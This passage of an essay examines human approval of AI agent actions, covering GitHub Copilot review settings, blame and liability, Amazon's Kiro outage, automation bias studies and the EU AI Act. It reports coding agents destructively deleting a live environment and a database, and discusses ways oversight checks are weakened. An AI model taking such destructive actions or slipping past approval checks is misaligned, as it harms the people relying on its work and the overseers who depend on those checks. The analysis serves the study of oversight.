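GitHub has also made some human checks optional. When Copilot changes code, the project's automated jobs, such as tests, normally don't run until a person clicks a button. The person is supposed to inspect the changes first, because these jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. This approval step slows down testing, and GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators remove it.

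The more important change is an optional feature that lets Copilot's review count as a required approval. Administrators can limit it to certain files, but GitHub's announcement does not specify whether Copilot can approve a pull request it wrote. If it can, a project that requires only one approval could accept an agent's work with the consent of only one person, the developer who asked for it.

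An AI reviewer has no teammate to please and no other work to get back to, so it avoids some of the incentive problems of a human colleague. But if the same or a similar model wrote the code, the reviewer may miss the same errors that model missed, much as Citibank's three approvers shared a false belief.

Copilot may influence reviews even when a person makes the decision, because every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. A colleague who reads this first is in a similar position to the second checkers in Berlin who could see their partner's results. The checkers who had other tasks checked less, while those with only one task did about as well as people working alone. A company could test how its own reviewers respond by hiding the assessment from half of them until they have decided, then comparing how many known bad changes each group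 refused.

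## Who is blamed when an approved action goes wrong

An approver who lets a bad request through may face accountability, liability or blame. Accountability means having to explain the decision to someone, such as a manager or a regulator. Liability means having to pay for the harm. Blame means that other people think the approver was at fault, whether or not they ask for an explanation or money.

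Blame, accountability and legal liability can fall on different people. After the 2022 trading error, regulators fined Citigroup's London business, although a trader had clicked OK. Employees who approve an agent's actions are in a similar position, because injured customers usually sue the company, which has more money. The employees mostly risk blame and accountability at work, which can lose them a promotion or a job. A freelance developer who approves their own agent's actions may bear all three.

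### What other people see of each decision

An approver can approve or refuse, and the request can be good or bad, so there are four possible outcomes:

| Decision | Request | Who notices, and when | Usual effect on the approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Good | Hardly anyone, because the work carries on | None, or a reputation for being quick |
| Approve | Bad | A customer, colleague or auditor, minutes or years later, or nobody | Blame, if someone traces the harm to the approval |
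| Refuse | Good | Whoever wanted the work done, at once | Complaints, delay and a demand for reasons |
| Refuse | Bad | Often nobody, because the harm never happens | Little credit, and perhaps the same complaints |

How soon people discover a bad approval depends on the harm it causes. Customers notice within minutes if an agent deletes a live database, but the company may never find out if an agent sends out the wrong file.

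Suppose a needless refusal costs an approver $1 in lost time and irritated colleagues, and being blamed for a bad approval costs them $500. If the approver were blamed for every bad approval, they would do best to refuse any request with more than about a 0.2% chance of being bad. But if only half of bad approvals were discovered, and colleagues traced only a fifth of those to the approver, a bad approval would cost the approver $50 on average, and the threshold for refusal would rise to about 2%.

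Approvers also get uneven feedback, because they soon hear about good requests they refused but may hear nothing about bad ones they approved. Even a conscientious approver could gradually conclude that they refuse too much, without learning that they also approve too much.

### The moral crumple zone

When harm comes to light, the approver may get more blame than they deserve. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even though the operator had little control over it. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

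One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Two weeks later, a newspaper blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that this account left out the designers of the control room, the managers who had put up with a faulty filter system for weeks, and the regulators who had neglected valve maintenance.

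The agent is supposed to wait for consent, which seems to give an approver more control than those operators. But the power to refuse helps little if the approver cannot tell which requests to refuse. A reasonable test for blame is whether a careful person with the same screen, time and workload would have refused.

By that test, Elish's idea fits the approver who sees only that report.csv is going to an approved auditor. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused more bad requests when they could see the full log, so whoever chose the short display shares responsibility for what approvers miss. Elish's idea also fits some engineers who act on an agent's analysis. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an agent at Amazon that investigated an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning and wrote a diagnosis in under 14 minutes. The engineer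 on call read it and chose the next step by typing one sentence. If the diagnosis had been wrong, the engineer would have been accountable for a decision based on evidence the agent had gathered.

The idea fits Anthropic's testers less well, because the dangerous command was on the screen and they could have refused it. Blaming them would not simply be a mistake about who had control, but 86% of them approved the command. When nearly everyone fails a check, the company that relies on it is also at fault, and replacing the approver will not help much.

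Engineer Alexey Grigorev's coding agent erased the database behind his website, including years of course data. After a setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent misidentified what was safe to delete (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). Grigorev wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and had removed safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish. He had chosen that arrangement himself, so he had much more control than an employee answering prompts in a system designed by others.

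Approval can also make it easier to single out one person for blame. The operators at Three Mile Island never signed an approval to drain the reactor, but an approval log, which companies may also keep for regulators, shows who approved an action. Decisions to shorten the approval prompt or raise the approver's workload seldom leave such a clear record.

### The disruption at Amazon in December 2025

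In December 2025, a disruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending on Amazon's cloud, in one region in mainland China. According to the technology news site GeekWire, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that four people familiar with the matter had described a 13-hour interruption. They said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent work without human intervention, and that this and another recent outage were "small but entirely foreseeable".

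The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the user's permissions, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*. In both cases, the engineers made changes without a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon published a rebuttal that attributed the disruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that determines what a person or program can do). Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user changes its settings.

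Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It later told GeekWire that the other event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Much of both accounts could be true. The agent may have chosen a destructive way to do its task, which narrower permissions would have prevented and a second approver might have stopped. But even if the role was misconfigured, the engineer was not necessarily at fault. If the permissions were broader than expected, the engineer may not have known what the role allowed, and someone else may have set it up.

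Amazon's statements also leave unclear whether Kiro asked for permission before the deletion. If it asked and the engineer agreed, the engineer approved the deletion carelessly or without enough information. If the engineer had set Kiro to act without asking, nobody approved the deletion. The case is therefore better evidence of what happens without a second check than of how well people perform one.

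Corey Quinn, who writes a newsletter about AWS, thinks Amazon sacrificed its engineers' reputations to protect an AI product. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) contrasts the terse notices that AWS posts after ordinary outages with the rebuttals it published when journalists linked outages to AI. Amazon does have an interest in whether AI is blamed, since it sells Kiro and reportedly had a target for how many of its own developers used AI. But Amazon named no engineer and mentioned no discipline in its statements, and it changed its procedures as well as pointing to user error.

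Amazon's changes included mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. A peer might well have noticed a plan to delete a live environment, but would also become the next person to blame if the review failed. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether", though this is a single anonymous account.

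### The reported sign-off rule

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026, including one that locked shoppers out of the checkout for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where managers were to discuss it.

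The newspaper also reported a new approval rule. According to Rogelberg's *'Proceed with caution'* (2026), an email from senior vice president Dave Treadwell described plans to have more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. Amazon added that its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact" than it should have had. Amazon still called the mistake a user error, but it also gave the systems' designers some responsibility, much as Elish recommends.

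Amazon may have tightened approvals in a different way. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes reports, based on internal documents, of a 90-day period of extra approvals and documentation for changes to about 335 critical retail systems. Amazon's denial would be consistent with a rule that covered every change to those systems, with or without AI, or with a proposal for senior sign-off that managers discussed but never adopted. The public accounts do not show which of these happened.

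Under a rule like the reported one, senior engineers would be accountable for changes they had not written, as well as for their own work. Their experience should help them spot mistakes, but they may have little time to look. Nolan cites a 2025 survey in which nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output took up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17% of junior engineers. The junior engineers might also take less care, as with other double checks.

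### Whether accountability makes people check

People who expect to answer for a decision may examine it more carefully, which is the case for holding approvers to account. Psychologists tested this idea with automated flight aids long before companies had AI agents. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, shows how much difference such an aid can make. She gave 80 students a simulated flying task that required them to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its danger zone. Half the students had an aid that told them when to respond and what to do.

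The aid did not flag six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, although they knew that their other instruments were always right and the aid was not. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to miss events that an automated aid overlooked or to follow its wrong instructions. This is good evidence that expecting to answer for a decision can increase checking, at least in a short laboratory task.

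Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that imposing accountability on professional pilots in a flight simulator made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable. The experimenters' instructions may have added little because pilots already feel responsible for a flight. Someone clicking through an agent's prompts probably starts with a weaker sense of responsibility, so accountability might affect them more.

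In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under certain conditions. People must know they will be held accountable before they make up their minds, and they must not know which answer their audience prefers. The audience should also care about accuracy and about how the decision was reached, not just how it turned out. Many approvers fail the second condition because they know their colleagues and managers want them to approve.

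Judging approvers by outcomes is especially unreliable when bad requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is bad and each approver decides 1,000 requests. If approvers catch only 13.6% of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did, about 42% of them would still approve no bad requests, by luck. If careful approvers catch 90%, about 10% of them would approve at least one. Blaming everyone who approved a bad request would therefore punish some careful approvers and miss many careless ones.

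Accountability for outcomes can work well in other settings. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those accountable for their results made more accurate forecasts than those accountable for their reasoning. But forecasters eventually learned whether they were right about each question and could adjust. Most approvers get no such feedback on the requests they approve.

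Wilkins notes in an Arizona State University thesis that much of the research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people. None of the experiments described here involved an agent waiting for permission, so it is unknown how far holding approvers of agent actions accountable would raise their catch rate.

### How jurors treat someone who overrules an AI

Blame can also depend on what the AI recommended. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) had about 1,300 US adults act as jurors in a written case. A patient was suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some participants read that an AI had missed it too, and others read that the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed.

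When the AI had found the brain bleed, 73% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed it. For the cancer, the figures were 79% and 64%. A radiologist who agreed with the AI was not clearly blamed less than one who had not used AI. Participants tended to blame the radiologist less when they were told how often the AI was wrong.

Participants responded individually to a short story, without hearing evidence or debating it as a jury would. Because the radiologists in the story always made a harmful mistake, the experiment does not show how people judge someone who correctly overrules an AI or who causes a needless delay by being too cautious.

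The closest parallel to an agent approver is someone who approves a pull request after an AI reviewer has flagged a problem. If the code then fails, the approver will look at fault for ignoring the warning. This gives them a reason to investigate warnings, which is useful when the warnings are good. But it also gives them a reason to refuse flagged changes they believe are fine, because approving against a warning is hard to defend afterwards.

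### Whether the user or the developer should pay

Liability affects developers as well as users. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a user who chooses between a safe option, which earns nothing, and a risky action, which earns *V* but causes harm *H* to other people with probability *q*. If harm occurs, the user also loses *d* in reputation, whoever pays for the damage.

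The AI advises the user on whether to act. Its advice is correct with probability *p* and otherwise amounts to a coin toss. The user can pay *k* for a check that exposes worthless advice with probability *m*. Let *L* be the user's total loss from a harmful action, which is *H* + *d* if the user is liable and only *d* if the developer is. After favourable advice, checking is better for the user than going ahead unchecked when

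*m* × probability that the advice is worthless × (*qL* − *V*) > *k*

The term in brackets is what the user saves by not acting on worthless advice. If the developer pays for the harm, *L* shrinks and the user has less reason to check. The following figures come from applying the model's formulas to an action that earns $10 and has a 20% chance of causing $100 of harm. A check costs 50 cents and catches half of worthless advice.

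| User's reputation at stake | Who pays for the harm | Reliability of the AI (*p*) at which the user checks |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | User | 30% to 87% |
| $10 | Developer | Never |
| $100 | User | 50% to 95% |
| $100 | Developer | 27% to 85% |

A user who is not liable and has little reputation to lose follows all favourable advice without checking. A user with more reputation to lose checks even when the developer pays. Once the AI is reliable enough, the user stops checking under any arrangement, as in the earlier models.

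Making the user liable gives them the right incentives in this model because they bear the whole cost of the harm. But it removes the developer's reason to improve the AI. Customers cannot see how much the developer has invested in accuracy, so the developer cannot charge more for it, and only the prospect of paying damages makes the investment worthwhile. De Chiara and colleagues therefore favour user liability only when it leads to checks that matter. Once the basic technology is accurate enough to do without checks, they find developer liability better.

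Another option is to make the developer pay only if the user has checked the advice. This would give both sides an incentive to take care, but a court would need more proof of the check than a record that somebody clicked "approve".

In the model, the user is a single person who gains from the action, decides whether to check it and pays for any harm. In a company, the employer usually gains and pays, while an employee with far less at stake decides whether to check, so making the employer liable does not by itself make the employee check. Making the employee liable for the full loss would in theory fix this, but few employees could pay for a lost database, and few would take a job on those terms.

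Some developers voluntarily take on part of the risk. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over material generated by its AI. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can encourage customers to use the AI and can commit the developer to improving it. By the same logic, it could make customers less inclined to check what they publish.

### When blame makes approvals worse

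A heavier penalty for bad approvals does not always lead to more checking, because an approver can also avoid blame by refusing. Suppose one request in 100 is bad, a $2 check reveals half of the bad ones, and each refusal costs the approver $5 in complaints and delay. The approver's average cost per request is then roughly:

| Penalty for a bad approval | Approve without checking | Check, then decide | Refuse without checking | Cheapest choice |
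|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1 | $2.50 | $5 | Approve everything |
| $500 | $5 | $4.50 | $5 | Check |
| $1,000 | $10 | $7 | $5 | Refuse everything |

Checking is the approver's cheapest choice only if the penalty is between about $400 and $600. Above that, refusing everything is cheaper. If each refusal cost the approver $20, checking would stay cheapest up to a penalty of about $3,600. Complaints about needless refusals are therefore somewhat useful, because they discourage approvers from refusing everything to protect themselves.

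People sometimes become more cautious when they have to justify their decisions. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability Amplifies the Status Quo Effect When Change Creates Victims*, studied decisions about a drug that would help some patients and harm others. When the drug was not already on sale, people who had to justify their decisions were more reluctant to allow it. An approver who fears blame may likewise refuse an unusual but useful action. But few agent approvers seem to be that cautious, since Claude Code users still approve 97% of prompts.

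Some approvers may respond by improving the record of their decisions without deciding more carefully. If managers ask for a reason with every approval, an approver can paste in the same sentence each time, as Cigna's doctors could reportedly paste in a denial that a nurse had written. The log would then look like evidence of careful review, even though the catch rate had stayed the same.

Blame can also encourage approvers to defer to a machine. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer systems can weaken users' sense of responsibility and so erode accountability. An employer could make this worse by allowing "I followed the system" as an excuse. Approvers who doubted an AI reviewer's verdict would then be safer accepting it, because they alone would be blamed if they overruled it and were wrong.

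Fear of blame gives approvers a reason not to report their mistakes. An approver may be the first to realise that a request they approved was harmful, and an early report could limit the damage. Grigorev published an account of his own mistake, which let other users learn from it, but an employee who expected a disciplinary hearing might wait to see whether anyone else noticed.

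## Approval as proof of compliance

Companies also have to answer to regulators, auditors and large customers for what their agents do. They can produce a log as evidence that a person approves every important action. Sociologists of organisations have long argued that a control adopted for this purpose may satisfy outsiders while doing little about the problem it is supposed to solve. If they are right, employers may reward approvers for recording that they checked an action, whether or not they did.

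### From outside pressure to a record of checks

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often set up offices and procedures because outsiders expect any well-run organisation to have them. The procedures bring legitimacy, which helps to attract money and deflect criticism. But they may not suit the daily work, so staff carry on much as before. Meyer and Rowan called this gap between formal rules and actual practice "decoupling". It can happen without anyone lying, because managers can avoid inspecting the work closely and assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

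Vague laws make decoupling easier. Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) used a survey of 346 American organisations to study how employers responded to laws against discrimination at work. The laws did not spell out what an employer had to do, so many employers created equal opportunity offices and wrote formal rules as visible signs of compliance. The people who run such an office may push for real change, but an employer could get much of the benefit just by having the office.

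Outsiders reward visible signs of compliance because they can check them. An inspector can quickly confirm that a company has an approval step, but can't tell whether it works without knowing which requests should have been rejected. Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself, and that auditing can become a ritual that reassures people without telling them much.

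A 1999 inspection of an American research university shows how much a visible system can matter. *Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) describes the inspection and calls the university Eastern. Eastern had more than 500 laboratories and no history of toxic spills or radioactive leaks. Inspectors from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recorded more than 3,000 violations there in five days, but the agency and the university considered all but one minor. The major failure was that departments had no uniform practices and the inspectors could not tell who was responsible for what. Some laboratories had never had an accident but could not show how they prevented one. The inspectors' concern was reasonable, because a laboratory with a clean record may just have been lucky.

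A company therefore gains from having a record of checks, but its approvers gain only if managers judge them as outsiders judge the company, by whether each case has a signature and not by whether the approver examined it. Managers have less reason to do this when the company itself would bear the loss from a bad approval, for example if an agent deleted the company's own database. But if an agent wrongly cuts off someone's food assistance, the claimant bears most of the loss, and outsiders may judge the agency largely on whether a person signed. The argument is therefore strongest for approvals that protect people outside the organisation.

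### Banks that appointed chief risk officers

A visible control could be worse than none if it makes other people less careful. Some evidence comes from banks' chief risk officers, the senior executives who manage a bank's exposure to losses. The position became more common after American lawmakers and regulators tightened the rules on risk in the early 2000s. In one group of 157 large banks, fewer than 1% had a chief risk officer in 2000 and nearly 27% had one by 2008.

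*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) studied these banks' use of derivatives from 1995 to 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or an interest rate. According to the University of Toronto, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds, which are credit derivatives, and options and swaps agreed privately rather than traded on an exchange. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer. If these banks had been expanding all their trading, they would probably have used more of those too.

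Pernell and colleagues offer two explanations. Risk experts had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s, and they won it back by promising higher profits for a given amount of risk, which made the new derivatives attractive to them. The appointments may also have led managers of trading desks to police their own risk-taking less, because someone senior now seemed to be handling it. Pernell and colleagues call this "organizational licensing", after moral licensing in psychology, in which people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad.

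The study does not settle whether appointing a chief risk officer caused the rise in derivatives. Banks chose whether to appoint one, and a bank that planned to trade complicated derivatives had an obvious reason to hire someone who understood them. Licensing is also harder to establish than the rise itself, because researchers cannot tell from a bank's holdings how closely its managers were watching themselves.

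The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a better test possible by requiring banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer, and publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion to have a risk committee on the board. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to compare banks that the law had forced to make these changes with banks that had already made them. Risk committees had no effect on risk, and there was weak evidence that chief risk officers increased it. In a second comparison, between banks just above and just below the size thresholds, neither change affected risk.

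These results do not contradict the earlier study, because Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured risk by swings in banks' share prices, not by their derivatives, and looked at appointments that banks had to make after the financial crisis. Banks did become less risky after the law passed, but apparently not because of the new posts and committees. They also wrote more about risk, using the word an average of 170 times per annual report in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

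A risk officer's power seems to matter more than the job title. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored 74 large American bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management. The score depended on whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also depended on the banking experience of the directors who oversaw risk and how often they met.

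Banks with higher scores in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage-backed securities that did so much damage in the financial crisis, and a smaller share of their loans went bad in 2007 and 2008. From 2000 to 2008, a rise of one standard deviation in the score went with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in tail risk, a measure of how much a bank's shares lost on the stock market's worst days. Cautious banks may both avoid risk and give their risk managers more power, which would exaggerate the effect. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to correct for this by comparing each bank with itself over time and adjusting for its past risk, but a change in a bank's attitude to risk could still have affected both its score and its tail risk.

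Chief risk officers are a loose comparison for people who approve agents' actions. A reviewer clearing a queue is not an executive and has no plan to promote derivatives or anything like them. Licensing is easier to apply here, because an engineer who knows that a person will approve an agent's actions might give the agent broader permissions than it would otherwise get. Suppose an agent would make 100 bad requests in a year and narrow permissions would block 60 of them. If the company kept the permissions broad because it had an approver, and the approver caught only 13.6% of the bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did, about 86 would get through, compared with 40 under narrow permissions and no approver.

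Nobody seems to have tested whether engineers set an agent's permissions differently when they expect a person to approve its actions. A company could ask engineers to set permissions for the same agent, tell a random half that a person would approve its actions, and compare the permissions each half chose.

### Safety staff who changed what people did

Eastern University's response to its failed inspection suggests that decoupling is avoidable. The university agreed with the EPA to build a safety management system over five years. It made scientists responsible for compliance and appointed coordinators in the academic departments to help them. The coordinators had worked in laboratories or had some general knowledge of safety, but were not specialists in the hazards. Huising, Silbey and a team of fieldworkers observed the process from 2001 to 2007.

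At first, the coordinators had little guidance except paperwork. One guideline read, "Are chemicals stored appropriately when not in use?" It did not define appropriate storage or specify how long a chemical had to sit untouched before it was "not in use". The coordinators could have just ticked the box, but they met every week to compare problems and questioned scientists, maintenance staff and people at other universities.

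One of these problems was that some scientists were pouring chemical waste into small sinks because they believed that tanks in the basement would purify it. The coordinators discovered that some buildings had such tanks, but others had never had them or had lost them in renovations. Scientists had learned the habit in a building where it was allowed and kept it when they moved. A log of approved disposals might not have exposed the mistake, since these scientists thought the practice was safe.

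The coordinators pressed for a single rule, and the university put stickers above laboratory sinks listing 11 categories of substance that could go down the drain. The university's specialists objected that no one list could be right for every laboratory. The coordinators agreed the list was imperfect but thought a simple, cautious rule would produce better compliance overall. In the seventh year after the agreement, the EPA declared the university compliant.

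According to Huising and Silbey, this approach depended on three conditions. Outside inspectors were going to return, the coordinators had plenty of unscheduled time, and their managers mostly left them to work out the details. The coordinators also had some independence from the central safety office because they reported to the heads of academic departments. With that support, they openly criticised the office's leaders.

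The coordinators' influence also depended on other people's power to stop work. A city inspector had recently emptied a building and kept it empty until he was satisfied that its corridors were clear. An interruption like that can ruin an experiment, so scientists had a practical reason to welcome advice they might otherwise have treated as a nuisance, and they begged the coordinators to find out what would pass inspection.

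Routine contact can also help. *To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) compared two professional groups that oversaw safety in the same university laboratories. One kept doing the laboratories' everyday chores and gained enough authority that researchers complied voluntarily. The other handed off the chores and saw researchers mainly at annual inspections and training sessions. Researchers complained to management about this second group, and it eventually lost its responsibilities.

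The fieldwork at Eastern covers one university with unusually committed leaders, and there was no similar university without coordinators for comparison. The EPA's verdict is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because it is partly another judgement about a system. The agency accepted that some rules were still not perfectly followed but was convinced that the university could now detect lapses and respond to them. Still, the fieldworkers saw staff find a real hazard that the official documents had missed, which a count of offices or policies could not have shown.

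Work like this is hard to present to an auditor. *Accountability infrastructures* (Huising and Silbey, 2021), a review of research on compliance staff, found that outsiders tend to expect one stable account of how an organisation complies, which discourages staff from describing local exceptions and experiments. Even Eastern's senior managers attributed the best coordinators' success to individual talent and did not notice how much the coordinators had learned from each other.

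People who approve agents' actions often lack what made these compliance staff effective. Users who approve their own agents' actions are not independent of the task. A reviewer with a few minutes per case has no time to find out what a script does or to talk to whoever configured the agent. Refusing an action may also achieve little if the agent can try another route and the only reaction is a complaint about delay. A small team that handled only high-risk actions, could question the engineers and could suspend the agent until they fixed a problem would be much more like Eastern's coordinators.

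### The EU's human oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits. An agent that drafted decisions on food assistance, as in AWS's example, would probably count as high-risk in the EU, but a coding agent that asks to run a command usually would not.

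The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, and intervene or override it. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision, because it lets the form of oversight vary with the system's risks, autonomy and use. The main exception is software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, which is similar to the maker-checker rule.

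The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the support they need. The authority requirement is useful because an overseer who cannot refuse anything provides no protection. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

The Act does not set a minimum catch rate or require deployers to measure one. A regulator could still argue that oversight is ineffective if the overseers miss most bad outputs. But training certificates, job descriptions and logs are much easier for a deployer to produce than evidence of what its overseers catch. Mitchell and colleagues make the related criticism that governance frameworks in general describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at every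 decision.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. It will therefore be some time before anyone knows what evidence regulators will accept.

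Ben Green argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies call for. But the promise of oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable, so governments can adopt tools they might otherwise have had to reject or improve. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it, which puts that person in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

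There is a lot of evidence for Green's claim that people are poor overseers, but much of it concerns people who use an algorithm's prediction to make a decision, such as a judge with a risk score. An approver may find it easier to judge a single action by an agent, at least when the display explains what the action will do. Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test because it depends on what governments would have done without the promise of human oversight. If they would have used the same system without oversight, even a poor overseer is an improvement. The AI Act also imposes risk management, accuracy and other requirements on providers of high-risk systems, so human oversight is not its only protection.

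Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it properly. This would address the weakness in the sociological argument's starting point, because outsiders would ask for proof that the control works. An agency that wanted permission to use an agent would then have a reason to test its approvers.

### What approval logs record

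In one guide for companies that deploy agents, AWS recommends logging who reviewed a request, when the system notified them and when they answered, along with the operation, the decision and any escalation to someone else. One of the benefits the guide lists is an "auditable record that satisfies compliance requirements". AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* also recommends recording the reviewer's reasons and suggests monitoring how many cases are waiting.

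The guides are not indifferent to scrutiny. The first warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping, and that review becomes a formality when reviewers see only the proposed action. It tells companies to show reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, and to look periodically for signs of fatigue. But neither guide tells companies to measure the catch rate, and the recommended records cannot supply it on their own:

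| What the company records | What it shows | Why it is not enough to establish scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's identity | Who answered | The reviewer may not have read the request |
| Times of notification and response | How long the answer took | A case could wait three hours unopened and then get two seconds of attention |
| Decision | The approval rate | The rate also depends on how many requests were bad |
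| Reason | What the reviewer wrote | The reviewer can paste in the same sentence each time |
| Escalation | That the case went to someone else | It may have moved on only because nobody answered |
| Number of cases waiting | Whether reviewers are keeping up | The queue also shrinks if they approve without reading |

The AI Act's logging rules have a similar gap. For remote biometric identification, they require the log to identify the people who verified a match, but not to record whether those people were right.

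An auditor could reread a sample of approved requests, but when bad requests are rare, a sample with no mistakes is weak evidence that the approver reviews carefully. Suppose one request in 1,000 is bad, 97% of requests are approved, and the auditor recognises every bad one. If an approver catches 90% of bad requests, a sample of 500 approvals has about a 95% chance of containing no mistakes. If an inattentive approver catches only 13.6%, the chance is still about 64%. The auditor would have to read about 3,400 of the inattentive approver's approvals to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

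The auditor would also have to reread refusals to estimate the catch rate. Concentrating on riskier types of request or planting known errors would reduce the work. AWS advises storing the full context of each decision, which would let the auditor see what the reviewer had in front of them. A company could also mark approvals that later turned out to be harmful, but that would count only the mistakes somebody noticed.

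## What vendors and employers measure

Vendors and employers rarely know an approver's catch rate, but they can easily count how often an agent stops for a person or how much code a team merges. These counts matter to approvers if employers use them to judge staff. They can also influence how often vendors make their agents ask for permission.

### How refusals and approvals affect common figures

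| Figure | What it measures | After a careful refusal | After a careless approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per session | Times the agent stops to wait for a person | One interruption, and perhaps another when the agent tries again | One interruption |
| Length of unattended work | Time the agent works between interruptions | The agent may soon have to stop again | The agent carries on |
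| Pull requests merged | Code changes that enter the main version | One fewer, or one delayed | One more, at once |
| Suggestions accepted | Share of the agent's proposals that people accept | Falls | Rises |
| Share of staff using AI | Percentage who use an AI tool in a given period, often a week | No change | No change |

Careless approvers tend to do better on every figure except the last. Even that one could fall if people who check everything find the agent too slow and stop using it.

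A bad approval can also add two merged pull requests to the count, one for the faulty change and one for its fix. Suppose a developer reviews 20 pull requests, two of them bad. If the developer approves all 20 and colleagues later merge a fix for each bad one, the team records 22 merged pull requests. If the developer sends the two back and approves them after the agents correct them, the team records 20.

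### Whether these figures discourage scrutiny

The argument against such figures is that they count refusals as friction and leave out prevented accidents, yet companies judge products and staff by them. If all of this is true, vendors and approvers have more reason to avoid refusals than to prevent accidents.

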